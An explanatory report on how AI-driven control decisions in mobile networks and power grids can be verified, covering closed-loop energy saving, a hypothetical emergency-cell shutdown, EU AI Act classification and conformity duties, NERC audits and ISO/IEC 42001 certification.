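# How AI-driven decisions in networks and infrastructure can be verified: audit, conformance testing and runtime checks

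## What AI decides in infrastructure and why its decisions are hard to verify

Mobile networks, power grids and data centres depend on settings that need constant adjustment, such as transmitter power, the routing of current and the amount of cooling. Operators, the organisations that run this infrastructure and are responsible for its service, have long left much of this work to software that follows fixed rules. They now also use software that has learned from data what to adjust, and some of it changes the live system without a person approving each change.

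A controller is any software, with or without AI, that observes infrastructure and changes its settings. Verifying a controller, or one of its decisions, means gathering evidence that it meets stated requirements. This evidence can come from legal procedures, audits, laboratory tests, mathematical proofs and automatic checks in the running network. Most of these methods were developed for software whose behaviour was specified in advance. They suit AI controllers poorly in some respects, but in others AI controllers are no harder to check than the automation they replace. It is easy to confuse the difficulties specific to AI with those that any automation presents.

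### How a closed loop works

A closed loop is a cycle in which a controller measures, decides, acts and measures again without waiting for a person. One example is energy saving in mobile networks. A mobile network consists of cells, each with its own radio equipment. Some cells provide basic coverage over a wide area. Others, called capacity cells, add data speed where many people gather, but at night they still use electricity while serving almost nobody.

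*ONDT* (2026) describes such a loop running in a digital twin, a software model of a real network that is updated with measurements. In the open radio network it models, operators can install control applications from different suppliers. Those called xApps act in under a second, and those called rApps act over seconds or longer. An xApp collects measurements from the cells and passes them to an rApp. A machine-learning model inside the rApp estimates from the cells' recent use of radio capacity whether a given capacity cell can sleep through the next control period without harming service. If so, the rApp issues an energy-saving policy that switches the cell off. The rApp then monitors users' data speeds and switches the cell back on if service falls below the agreed limit. The loop saved about 35% of the energy, while throughput outage (users getting less speed than they should) rose by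 3 to 4 percentage points.

Only the switching-off step in that loop uses learning, while the waking step uses a simple limit. By contrast, the xApp in *Maximising Energy Efficiency in Large-Scale Open RAN* (Al-Tahmeesschi, Chu and colleagues, 2025) puts cells to sleep by fixed rules and uses a clustering algorithm to choose which sleeping cell to wake when a nearby cell runs out of capacity. "AI-driven energy saving" can therefore mean that AI chooses which cells to switch off or which to switch back on, and anyone who wants to verify the riskier step has to find out whether AI controls it.

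Control loops run at very different speeds, and faster loops leave less time for checking. Radio scheduling is one of the fast ones. A base station divides its radio spectrum among the connected phones again in every time slot, which in 5G lasts a millisecond or less, so no person can approve each allocation. The *AI-Native Networks White Paper* (2026), from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), assumes automatic execution wherever a response is needed within milliseconds. A single bad allocation does little damage because the next slot replaces it, so the operator needs evidence about the pattern over many thousands of allocations.

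Switching off a cell is a decision made on a timescale of minutes. In the emulated network that Al-Tahmeesschi and colleagues used, the shutdown alone took 10 to 20 seconds, because the transmitter lowers its power gradually so that phones can move to neighbouring cells. That is enough time for a fairly thorough automatic check. In principle, a person could check the decision too, but the number of decisions makes this difficult. According to TelecomTV's *Ericsson launches Agentic rApp as a Service on AWS*, Ericsson's network-optimisation software performs more than 100 million inferences a day across 11 million cells. The figure is the company's own, and an inference is one run of a model, which may or may not change anything. If one in a thousand inferences led to a change, engineers across all those networks would have 100,000 changes to approve each day.

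Rerouting power takes minutes to hours. A grid controller might forecast that a line will overload during the evening peak, then open and close switches to send the load along another path, or ask power stations to change their output. An engineer usually has time to study a simulation of the result first. A mistake can still be serious, because current redistributes over the connected lines as soon as a switch moves. If that overloads a second line, protective equipment may disconnect it and shift the load to a third before anyone in the control room can respond.

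### Advice, supervision and autonomy

A controller may give advice that an engineer can follow or ignore, act under human supervision, or act alone. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026) sorts AI agents into the same three modes and lets the operator move an agent between them during its life. Supervision can mean that a person must approve each action before it happens (human in the loop), or that the controller acts and the person steps in only for exceptions (human on the loop). In the second arrangement, if the person misses an alarm, the action goes ahead without anyone having reviewed it.

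When an AI controller goes from advising engineers to acting alone, the network can lose a check that nobody wrote down. An engineer who reads "switch off cell 12" may know that the valley behind it has no other mast, and leave the cell on. Results from the advisory period include the benefit of that knowledge, so they don't show how the controller will perform alone. *Concepts and Principles of Trust for Autonomous Networks including IMT-2020 and Beyond* (2025), from ITU-T, the United Nations' telecom standards arm, proposes that operators grant autonomy in grades. A network might be allowed to run itself in all scenarios until the next evaluation, only in some scenarios at specific times, or not yet.

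The telecom industry usually measures network autonomy on a scale from the TM Forum, an association of telecom companies, which runs from level 0 (manual) to level 5 (fully autonomous). *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III*, published in August 2026 by the NGMN Alliance, a group of mobile operators, reports that most operators are at level 2 or 3, but gives no count. At those levels, software automates tasks within separate parts of the network, AI helps people decide, and people at least give approval. Level 4, the target for the next few years, is a network that anticipates problems and pursues the operator's stated goals across all its parts with minimal human intervention. Level 5 would include systems that create new agents for situations nobody foresaw.

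A company's autonomy level does not show whether a person approved a particular decision. Radio scheduling runs unattended even in a level 2 network, and TelecomTalk's *Ericsson Introduces rApps for Energy-Efficient Network Management* describes a product that chooses power-saving features for radios on its own, in a closed loop. NICT judges that many of today's AI functions still analyse, predict and fine-tune, and do not yet issue commands for immediate execution. A high level also does not imply that a network uses AI. Forbes, Licciardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI in the evolution of Autonomous Networks*, a white paper from the European standards body ETSI, that the concept of an autonomous network does not depend on AI.

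### The emergency cell

Sharma, who works at Ericsson, describes a hypothetical case in which every component works but the result is dangerous. An autonomous energy-saving rApp searches for underused cells, correctly identifies one with no traffic, and orders it switched off. But this cell is the only one in its area that carries the emergency slice (a slice is a portion of the network that the operator reserves for one class of service). A management function translates the order into a configuration change, the network executes it, and the area loses emergency coverage. According to Sharma, telecom standards include no check between the model's output and that translation. Sharma proposes scoring how critical each decision is before it takes effect.

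A cell meant for emergencies carries no traffic on an ordinary night, so a controller that goes by load would rate it the best candidate in the region to switch off.

Published switching rules suggest that the scenario is plausible, because they tend to allow a cell to be switched off once it is empty. In *Energy Saving and Traffic Steering Use Case and Testing* (2024), the rApp can switch a cell off after a message that the cell is empty. The xApp described by Al-Tahmeesschi and colleagues may put a lightly loaded cell to sleep only if every phone on it has a neighbouring cell with a strong enough signal (at least −110 dBm) and less than half its capacity in use. A cell with no phones skips this test and goes to sleep unless it has only just woken up.

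In their network this does no harm. Of its 51 cells, 10 large ones provide area coverage and always stay on, and the xApp can control only the 41 small ones. The rule's safety therefore depends on the layout of the network, which the rule never checks. If a cell that is the only one covering its area is on the list of cells the xApp can control, through a clerical error or because a neighbouring mast has closed, the same xApp produces Sharma's case.

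The loop probably would not correct itself, even though it measures again after acting. In *ONDT*, a cell comes back on when its users' data speeds fall too low. In *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* (2026), it comes back on when the average load on neighbouring cells passes a threshold. A phone with no cell in reach reports no data speed and adds no load, so neither measurement would change. How bad the outcome is depends on details that Sharma leaves out, such as whether a rival operator's network covers the valley. In many countries, a phone can place an emergency call over a rival's network.

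The case also shows why engineers separate verification from validation. Verification asks whether the system meets its stated requirements. Validation asks whether those requirements are the right ones for the use people will make of it. Suppose the requirements for the rApp read: switch off only cells without traffic, and keep throughput outage below a limit. The rApp meets both, so it passes verification, and the requirements fail validation because nobody mentioned coverage. Add a rule that Sharma gives as an example, never to deactivate the last cell serving an emergency slice, and verification has something to catch. Somebody had to think of the rule first, though, and the operator's records have to show correctly which cells it covers. (Usage in the field is loose: the "validation" in Sharma's title consists largely of testing single outputs against rules, which is verification in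 this sense.)

### Three premises of conventional testing

NICT argues that conventional network testing assumes testers can isolate the thing under test, fix the conditions and repeat the result, and trace an outcome to its cause. It argues that AI control undermines all three assumptions, but says at one point that they cease to hold and shortly afterwards that they become difficult to maintain. The second claim is weaker and easier to defend. NICT supports its argument with constructed scenarios rather than measurements, and either claim needs a comparison with how ordinary automation actually behaves.

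In NICT's example of a conventional network, a router chooses paths by OSPF or BGP, two standard routing protocols. A tester can examine the router in isolation and find the reasons for its choices in its configuration file and routing table. In the AI version, traffic moves from path A to path B because an AI at the edge of the network predicted a surge, another in the cloud detected an imbalance in computing load, and a power constraint had cut the capacity of a data centre. Testing the router in isolation would show that it works correctly, but not why the traffic moved.

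Networks without AI can also go wrong when their parts interact. BGP routers choose paths from what other companies' routers announce, so a router can follow its configuration exactly and still misdirect traffic because of another company's mistake. Energy-saving controllers can also interact badly without AI. The design in *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* switches cells off and on using simple thresholds, and it still needs a rule to limit repeated switching.

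When controllers learn, conflicts between them need a different remedy. If two threshold controllers conflict, engineers can compare their rules to work out why, and the companies can write a limit into their contract. NICT describes a telecom company's AI adjusting bandwidth at the edge of the network during a surge while a cloud company's AI responds to a power shortage by moving computing work to the same place. Neither system takes account of the other, and the load piles up. Because the logic on each side keeps changing as it learns, a fixed agreement cannot cover every such conflict, so NICT wants a shared platform where the companies involved would test together.

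AI decisions are rather more repeatable than NICT suggests. A trained model with frozen parameters gives the same output for the same inputs unless the software draws random numbers, as it usually does with language models. Laboratories can also fix the inputs. Al-Tahmeesschi and colleagues note that simulations run identically if they use the same seed, the starting value for the random-number generator. *A Unified E2E Energy Efficiency Testing Framework for Open RAN* (2026) describes a set-up that lets testers reproduce one traffic scenario on different network emulators. Rule-based control can involve randomness too, and the rule-based half of Al-Tahmeesschi and colleagues' algorithm switches off an idle cell chosen at random. Conditions in a live network never repeat exactly, whether AI or fixed rules control it.

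A controller that keeps learning in service changes after it is tested, so the version in use is no longer the one that passed. A frozen model doesn't change, but its test results may not show how it handles untested inputs. If a rule puts a cell to sleep below 20% load, testers can try 19% and 21% and be fairly confident about the rest. A learned function of several hundred measurements has no such known threshold to test around. It may pass a thousand tests, with the same results every time, and still behave strangely on a combination of measurements that nobody tried.

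When several companies share a system, the cause of a failure is hard to trace even without AI. NICT warns that investigators will find each operator's AI logs in a different format and level of detail. With learned models, even a complete log doesn't explain a decision. Under rule-based control, NICT notes, conditions and results correspond, and responsibility can be traced to whoever designed the rule. A learned model's log shows the inputs and the output, but the reason for the decision lies in parameters that are hard to interpret. If the model has changed since, investigators can rerun the decision only if the operator kept both the old version and the inputs.

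Sharma's emergency cell is a poor example of opaque AI because the cause of the mistake is easy to trace. The cell was switched off because it had no load, and a ten-line script would make the same mistake. A reviewer might notice that coverage was missing by reading either the script or the list of the model's inputs. If coverage were included, the reviewer could see how the script used it, but the list of inputs wouldn't show whether the model gave it enough weight. Finding that out would take testing or a rule outside the model.

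### Organisation, product, decision, resulting state

Evidence about an AI controller can address four different questions, and the word "trusted" does not specify which. ITU-T applies the term to a network that works correctly as intended, and lets an operator authorise all or part of the network to run itself. In the emergency-cell case, the four questions differ as follows.

| Object of verification | Question in the emergency-cell case | What a good answer leaves open |
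|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Does the operator keep a record of sole-coverage cells, and does someone answer for the rApp? | Whether the rApp uses the record |
| Product | Does the rApp behave as specified on a set of test networks? | Whether any test network contains such a cell |
| Decision | Does "switch off this cell now" break a rule? | Whether the rules cover the case, and what other controllers are doing at the same moment |
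| Resulting state | Can a phone anywhere in the area still reach the emergency service? | What caused a gap, and whether it will recur |

A company, the product it buys and the orders that product issues can each fail independently. A well-run company can buy a faulty product, which may still issue harmless orders for months. A good product can issue a harmful order because the record of cells is out of date. Sharma explicitly says that the proposed checks assess individual outputs and do not certify that the model behind them is correct.

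The difference between a decision and the resulting state is easier to miss. Suppose either of two overlapping cells can cover a village alone, and two controllers each propose to switch a different one off. Each proposal passes a check against the current network, because the other cell is still on. If both are switched off, the village has no signal. The network can also end up in a bad state without a new decision by a controller. If one cell is safely switched off at eleven and a storm knocks out the other's mast at midnight, the village has no signal until the first cell is switched back on.

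## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, treats an AI controller much as older EU law treats a lift or a toy, as a product that must meet set requirements before anyone may sell it or put it to use. Conformity assessment is the procedure for checking the product against those requirements and declaring that it meets them. Most of the demanding requirements apply only to high-risk systems, so the first step is to determine whether an infrastructure controller is high-risk. Many controllers are not, and few duties apply to them.

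The energy-saving rApp from Sharma's emergency-cell case is useful for examining how the law applies, because it does ordinary optimisation work but can leave people unable to call an ambulance.

### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

The Act covers only AI systems, which are roughly machines that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, decisions or other outputs. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), some automated decision-making software falls outside that definition. An rApp whose trained model estimates whether a cell can sleep meets the definition. The Act almost certainly doesn't apply to a ten-line script that switches off any cell without load, because a person wrote its only rule, even though the script can cut off the same valley.

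If the controller is AI, the next stop is Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes certain uses in infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft, breaks the infrastructure test into three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The provider intends the system for use as a safety component.
2. The use concerns the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
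3. The organisation using the system is a designated "critical entity" under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, the EU's law on keeping essential services running.

That Directive lists providers of public communications networks under digital infrastructure, so a mobile operator can meet the third condition, but only if its government has designated it a critical entity. The same rApp can therefore be high-risk in one operator's network but not in another's. This is difficult for the supplier, which has to classify the product before selling it. Under the draft, buyers that are critical entities don't have to tell suppliers about their status, and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in their tender documents.

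Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition in July 2026, two months after the Commission published its draft. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation, but Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

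SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a German law firm's guide, finds both routes, purpose and consequence, in the Commission's draft too. But the draft's infrastructure chapter, as McCann FitzGerald summarises it, is narrower. There the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It might do so by detecting a dangerous situation or an urgent maintenance need, by preventing, limiting or mitigating harm, or by supervising another system that does one of these. Software that merely informs, supports or optimises is out, and so is software used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission illustrates the boundary with examples, among them these:

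| Infrastructure | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Critical digital infrastructure | Fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Network optimisation; prediction of network load; management of trouble tickets |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic; spotting heavy objects on vulnerable bridges | Traffic-flow analysis that changes nothing by itself |
| Water, gas and heating | A pressure sensor in drinking-water supply | Maintenance prediction for gas pipelines with independent safety systems; patrol robots that only detect |
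| Electricity | Anomaly detection for load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Demand forecasting, where other systems handle safety; outage warnings to a control room |

The Commission's electricity examples are hard to reconcile. Anomaly detection is high-risk when it supports decisions about grid stability, but not when it is used to "enrich" decision-making and a human operator checks it. Yet Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, another legal summary of the draft, reports that human involvement has no effect on classification. The Commission also accepts that a malfunction in a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes could mislead market players, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. It still does not classify the system as high-risk because the link to harm is not direct, although Article 6(1b) does not require a direct link.

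The Commission may still fix this. It published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, the Commission extended the comment deadline to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by October, and the Commission still presents the text as a draft. The final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. National regulators will probably follow it anyway, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

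### The traffic optimiser and the emergency cell

A traffic optimiser that only spreads phones across a mobile network's cells to keep data speeds up is easy to classify as not high-risk. The draft lists network optimisation as an example of what is not high-risk, Article 6(1a) supports the same conclusion, and a failure would only make videos buffer. Acting without human approval does not change the classification. The label "optimiser" would be misleading on roads, where a system that changes traffic lights can send two streams of cars into each other. The draft treats that system as high-risk.

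The emergency cell is harder to classify. The rApp's purpose is to save electricity, so it has no safety function, and its classification depends on what its failure would do. If it fails, someone in the valley may be unable to call an ambulance. The Commission's reasoning about road traffic supports the case for high-risk status, because it counts the obstruction of ambulances among the direct and immediate dangers of an intelligent traffic-control system. Preventing someone from calling an ambulance seems no less serious than obstructing one.

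On the other hand, the draft's infrastructure chapter requires direct protection of physical integrity, which an energy saver does not provide, and a rival's network might carry the call anyway. The Act also doesn't define "failure or malfunctioning". In Sharma's case the rApp does exactly what its designers intended, so a supplier could argue that it has not failed or malfunctioned, however bad its specification. That argument would be hard to defend under a safety law, but no court has ruled on it.

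A supplier's own sales material could make this rApp high-risk, even though the supplier would probably classify it today as just network optimisation. Under the Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the brochure promotes those uses. A careful supplier therefore has a legal reason to write "not for cells that provide sole or emergency coverage" in every document. That requirement was missing in Sharma's case, but writing it in a manual doesn't prevent the rApp from switching those cells off.

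AI also counts as high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under existing product law, such as the law on radio equipment. The European Parliament and Council have now largely excluded AI in base stations from this rule. Under the new Article 6(1c), the rule doesn't cover products that need third-party assessment only for reasons of spectrum use or interference that don't affect health and safety.

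Under the amended text and the current draft, AI that manages networks is not generally high-risk, despite the words "critical digital infrastructure". Scheduling, load prediction and most energy saving fall outside the high-risk category. The exceptions are systems that serve a protective function or whose failure could hurt someone. Power grids may contain more of these exceptions. The draft's clearest grid examples concern software that monitors, forecasts or warns, whereas a controller that opens and closes switches by itself can damage equipment or cut off power to a hospital. Article 6(1b) would be the obvious argument for classifying such a controller as high-risk.

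### Duties of the provider and the deployer

Suppose the supplier accepts that its rApp is high-risk when it controls emergency cells. The Act then divides the duties between a provider, here the supplier, and a deployer, here the mobile operator. The provider is generally the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) stresses that the provider's duties concern the specific product. A good general AI policy helps but doesn't fulfil them.

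Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and test the system against metrics it has defined beforehand. When identifying risks, the provider's staff should ask what happens when an idle cell is the only one in its area, but whether they find this risk depends on what they know about mobile networks.

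Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can later identify dangerous situations and follow how the system operates. It does not specify which fields infrastructure systems must record, and a log of inputs and outputs can satisfy it without including the reasons for a decision.

Article 14 requires human oversight, under which people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely. The provider builds the tools for this oversight into the system, and the deployer assigns competent people to use them. The article doesn't require a person to approve each action, so an operator can comply by having a person "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene, provided that this suits the risk.

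Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must be as resilient as possible to faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems, and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. If the system keeps learning in service, the provider must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs. The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements, so the provider must decide, for example, how often the rApp may wrongly switch off a needed cell, and defend that decision if a regulator asks.

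Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after the sale for as long as it runs, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the emergency cell is off and the valley loses coverage for a night, but nobody needs help, the disruption ends when the cell comes back on. It probably isn't irreversible, so the provider may have nothing to report under that heading. If someone dies because a call didn't go through, the provider must report it, since the definition of a serious incident also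 covers harm that a system causes indirectly.

Article 26 gives the deployer, here the operator, a shorter list of duties. The operator must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it sees a serious risk, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authority. It must also make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. This last duty is important here because the supplier must analyse risks, but the record of which cells are the only ones covering an area is held by the operator.

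An operator that builds its own controller is also a provider. Under Article 25, an operator also becomes a provider if it puts its brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns a system that wasn't high-risk into one that is, for instance by giving a general network agent control over a protective function. In these Article 25 cases, the original supplier must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But a supplier is exempt if it has clearly ruled out conversion into a high-risk system, a statement that also protects its own classification of the system. An operator that converts the system anyway takes on all of a provider's duties and may not receive the supplier's documents.

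### Who declares conformity

Providers of infrastructure systems under Annex III assess conformity themselves. Article 43(2), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* reproduces, prescribes a procedure called internal control for all the annex's areas except biometrics. This procedure involves no notified body (a certification company that a government has authorised to assess products). The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 43(2), but it added a list of codes for the kinds of AI that notified bodies can assess. Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems on that list.

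The procedure is short. According to SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider makes three checks:

- that its quality management system, the set of procedures by which it designs, tests and maintains its products, complies with Article 17;
- that the technical documentation shows the AI system to meet the requirements, including those of Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15;
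- that the design process and the post-market monitoring match the documentation.

The company then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system. Infrastructure systems go into a national register. Nobody outside the company has to read the file unless a customer or regulator asks for it.

There are reasonable arguments for letting providers assess their own systems. The provider knows the training data and design history, whereas an outside assessor mostly sees what the provider chooses to document. Requiring an outside certificate could also delay repairs, since a corrected model might have to wait for a certification body. The recitals of the original Act justify self-assessment by existing certifiers' limited experience and present it as suited to an initial phase. Capacity has since proved a problem, and the European Parliament and Council cite delays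 in setting up national conformity-assessment frameworks among their reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Providers that assess themselves can still be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching their obligations.

The drawback of self-assessment is that one company chooses the metrics, runs the tests and judges the results. This risks honest mistakes as well as dishonesty. A team that forgot coverage when it wrote the rApp's requirements will probably forget it again when it checks the rApp against them, and all three checks will succeed. An outside assessor who had seen other networks might ask about coverage, but outsiders also work from the documents they are given, and a notified body with no telecom engineers would be a poor judge of cell coverage.

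Classification, an earlier step in the process, is the weaker point. A provider that relies on Article 6(3), which exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, must document its reasoning and register the system. But a provider that decides its optimiser is not a safety component at all isn't using that exemption, and the text appears not to require it to write anything down. A regulator looking for wrongly classified controllers would find no file or register entry. Requiring a short written classification for every AI controller in a critical entity's network would address this problem, which outside certification of high-risk systems would not, and it would cost far less.

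Article 43(6) lets the Commission bring outside assessors into the procedure for infrastructure systems, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The duties don't apply yet, so there is no record of how well internal control works. National authorities still supervise these systems. The Commission's AI Office has taken over supervision of some systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, but the amended Article 75 excludes critical infrastructure.

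### Harmonised standards

The Act leaves most of the detail of what words like "appropriate" require to technical standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these, and they become harmonised standards once the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's request to the two bodies, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A provider may prove compliance in some other way, but if it follows the standards, a regulator who disagrees has to show what is wrong.

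CEN and CENELEC are late with the standards, having missed a deadline of April 2025 and then another in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. One standard is now in place, EN 18286 on quality management systems, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission published the reference. The others are still in development, though drafts on risk management and cybersecurity had gone out for public comment by May, according to Data Protection Report.

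EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system, in any sector. Following it produces evidence about the organisation, but doesn't help anyone decide whether an rApp is robust enough to control a cell that people depend on in an emergency. A provider of biometric systems must go to a notified body if there is no harmonised standard to apply, whereas infrastructure providers assess themselves whether or not a standard exists. Until product standards arrive, infrastructure providers largely decide for themselves what "appropriate" means, so two suppliers of similar controllers can both declare conformity even if their products differ considerably in robustness.

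### Dates, existing systems and substantial modification

The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 instead of the original 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Controllers already on the market or in service by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission's draft guidelines still give August 2026 as the cut-off, but the amended Article 111(2) has superseded that date. According to the European Parliament and Council, the exemption applies to the type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one unit before the date can keep selling identical units without any assessment. Even exempt systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities, which could include a city's traffic lights but not a private company's power grid.

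The design of an AI system usually changes over time, unlike that of a pressure valve. Neither the article nor its explanatory recital mentions retraining, so a supplier that retrains an exempt model on another year of network data has to judge for itself whether the design has changed. The rule also gives operators a reason not to redesign an old controller, even when a redesign might make it safer, because the change would end the exemption.

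Once a system has gone through conformity assessment, a substantial modification triggers a new one. A substantial modification is a change made after the system reaches the market or enters service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A recital in the original Act treats a "significant change" to an exempt system as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count. A supplier could declare that the rApp will retrain every month within stated performance limits, and then retrain it for years under that declaration. Extending the rApp's control from the small cells covered by the assessment to the large cells that provide basic coverage would almost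 certainly require a new assessment.

The definition concerns changes to the AI system. If a neighbouring mast closes and an ordinary capacity cell becomes the only cell serving the valley, the rApp is still the product that its provider assessed, and the declaration of conformity remains valid. The provider's monitoring or the operator's records might reveal the danger, but nobody has to repeat the conformity assessment because of the closure alone.

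## Auditing the organisation that operates the AI

An institutional audit examines the organisation that operates the AI, whereas conformity assessment examines the supplier's product. Auditors compare the operator's responsibilities, procedures and records with stated criteria and report any differences. They also examine whether the operator would notice if a mast closure left a valley with a single cell.

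Infrastructure companies were audited long before they used AI controllers, and the audit procedure needs little change. AI makes it harder to carry out because few of the binding criteria were written with AI in mind and the records can cover thousands of decisions a day.

### An audit of a grid company, step by step

North America's high-voltage grid has one of the stricter audit regimes in infrastructure. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, develops reliability standards with the industry. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves a standard, grid companies in the United States must follow it. Six regional organisations do most of the auditing for NERC. One of them might audit a transmission company whose control room uses AI software to forecast overloads and propose switching.

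Auditors start from criteria such as the NERC standard TOP-001, which requires the company to assess the state of its grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen if a line or a power station failed. NERC publishes worksheets that list the evidence auditors expect for each requirement. This makes audits predictable and comparable, but it also encourages a company to prepare for the worksheet and neglect risks it leaves out.

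Next the auditors settle the scope. They can't examine every requirement in depth, so they concentrate on those where a failure at this particular company would do the most damage. Companies that operate transmission lines or balance supply and demand are audited at least every three years. If a company lists its AI forecasting software as "decision support", the auditors may never look at it, even if engineers follow its proposals nearly every time. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends that operators keep an inventory of their AI components and of everything that relies on them. Auditors could use this inventory to set the scope.

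The company then has to give access to its records. It usually has about three months' notice, so it rarely has trouble producing its own documents, but it may have trouble getting the supplier's. If the forecasting model runs in the supplier's cloud, the company may not hold the logs or know when the supplier last changed the model. CISA advises operators to write audit capabilities into cloud contracts and to make suppliers explain how their products use AI. Without such clauses, a company may have only the model's output to show the auditors.

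Even the company's own records are too many to read, since one assessment every half hour adds up to more than 52,000 in three years. The auditors draw a sample and check that each assessment in it took place. For some, they also check who saw the forecast overload, what that person did, and whether the log matches the switching that followed.

Interviews test whether people work the way the documents describe. An auditor might ask the night-shift engineer how often she rejects the software's proposals, how she would run the shift without it, and who may turn it off. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and can miss safety information that the AI has missed. If the logs show that engineers approved 4,000 proposals in a row, each within two seconds, the company's human approval is only a formality.

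If the evidence is missing or contradicts a requirement, the auditors record a finding, which the company can dispute. If the finding stands, the company has to correct the cause by an agreed date and prove that it did so. The law allows fines of more than $1 million per violation per day, but minor violations that the company has already corrected usually bring no fine. Many cases begin without an auditor, because companies get credit for reporting their own violations.

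### AI under rules that don't mention it

NERC's standards place duties on the company, whatever software it uses. If an AI tool fails to complete a half-hourly assessment and nobody else does it, the company has broken TOP-001, just as if an engineer had forgotten. The company can't shift responsibility to the tool's supplier. But an auditor who confirms that every assessment took place still doesn't know whether the assessments were right.

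Another standard, TOP-010, comes closer. It requires a transmission operator to have a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis behind its assessments, showing that quality to control room staff, and acting when it is poor. An auditor could use it to ask how the company would notice drift, a change in the data, the environment or the model that makes earlier test results less valid. But the company chooses the quality criteria, so it can pass by following a procedure too lax to detect a model that has steadily worsened since a large solar farm opened nearby.

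NERC also requires companies to staff control-room posts with people who hold its certificate. There seems to be no equivalent requirement for the software that advises them, nor any reliability standard specific to AI. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a response to a US Department of Energy request about AI in grid operations and planning, emphasises AI's potential benefits for reliability, which auditors can't enforce as requirements. For now, auditors can hold a company to account for an AI controller only through general duties that apply equally to ordinary software.

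### Criteria written for AI

The best-known criteria for organisations that use AI are in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certification body can then audit the organisation and issue a certificate, normally valid for three years, with a shorter check each year.

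The certificate covers a management system. An operator could hold it and still switch off the emergency cell if its risk assessment process was sound but nobody involved thought of coverage. The organisation also defines which of its activities the certificate covers, so a regulator should read the scope statement before relying on a mobile operator's ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The certificate may cover a customer-service chatbot and nothing in the radio network.

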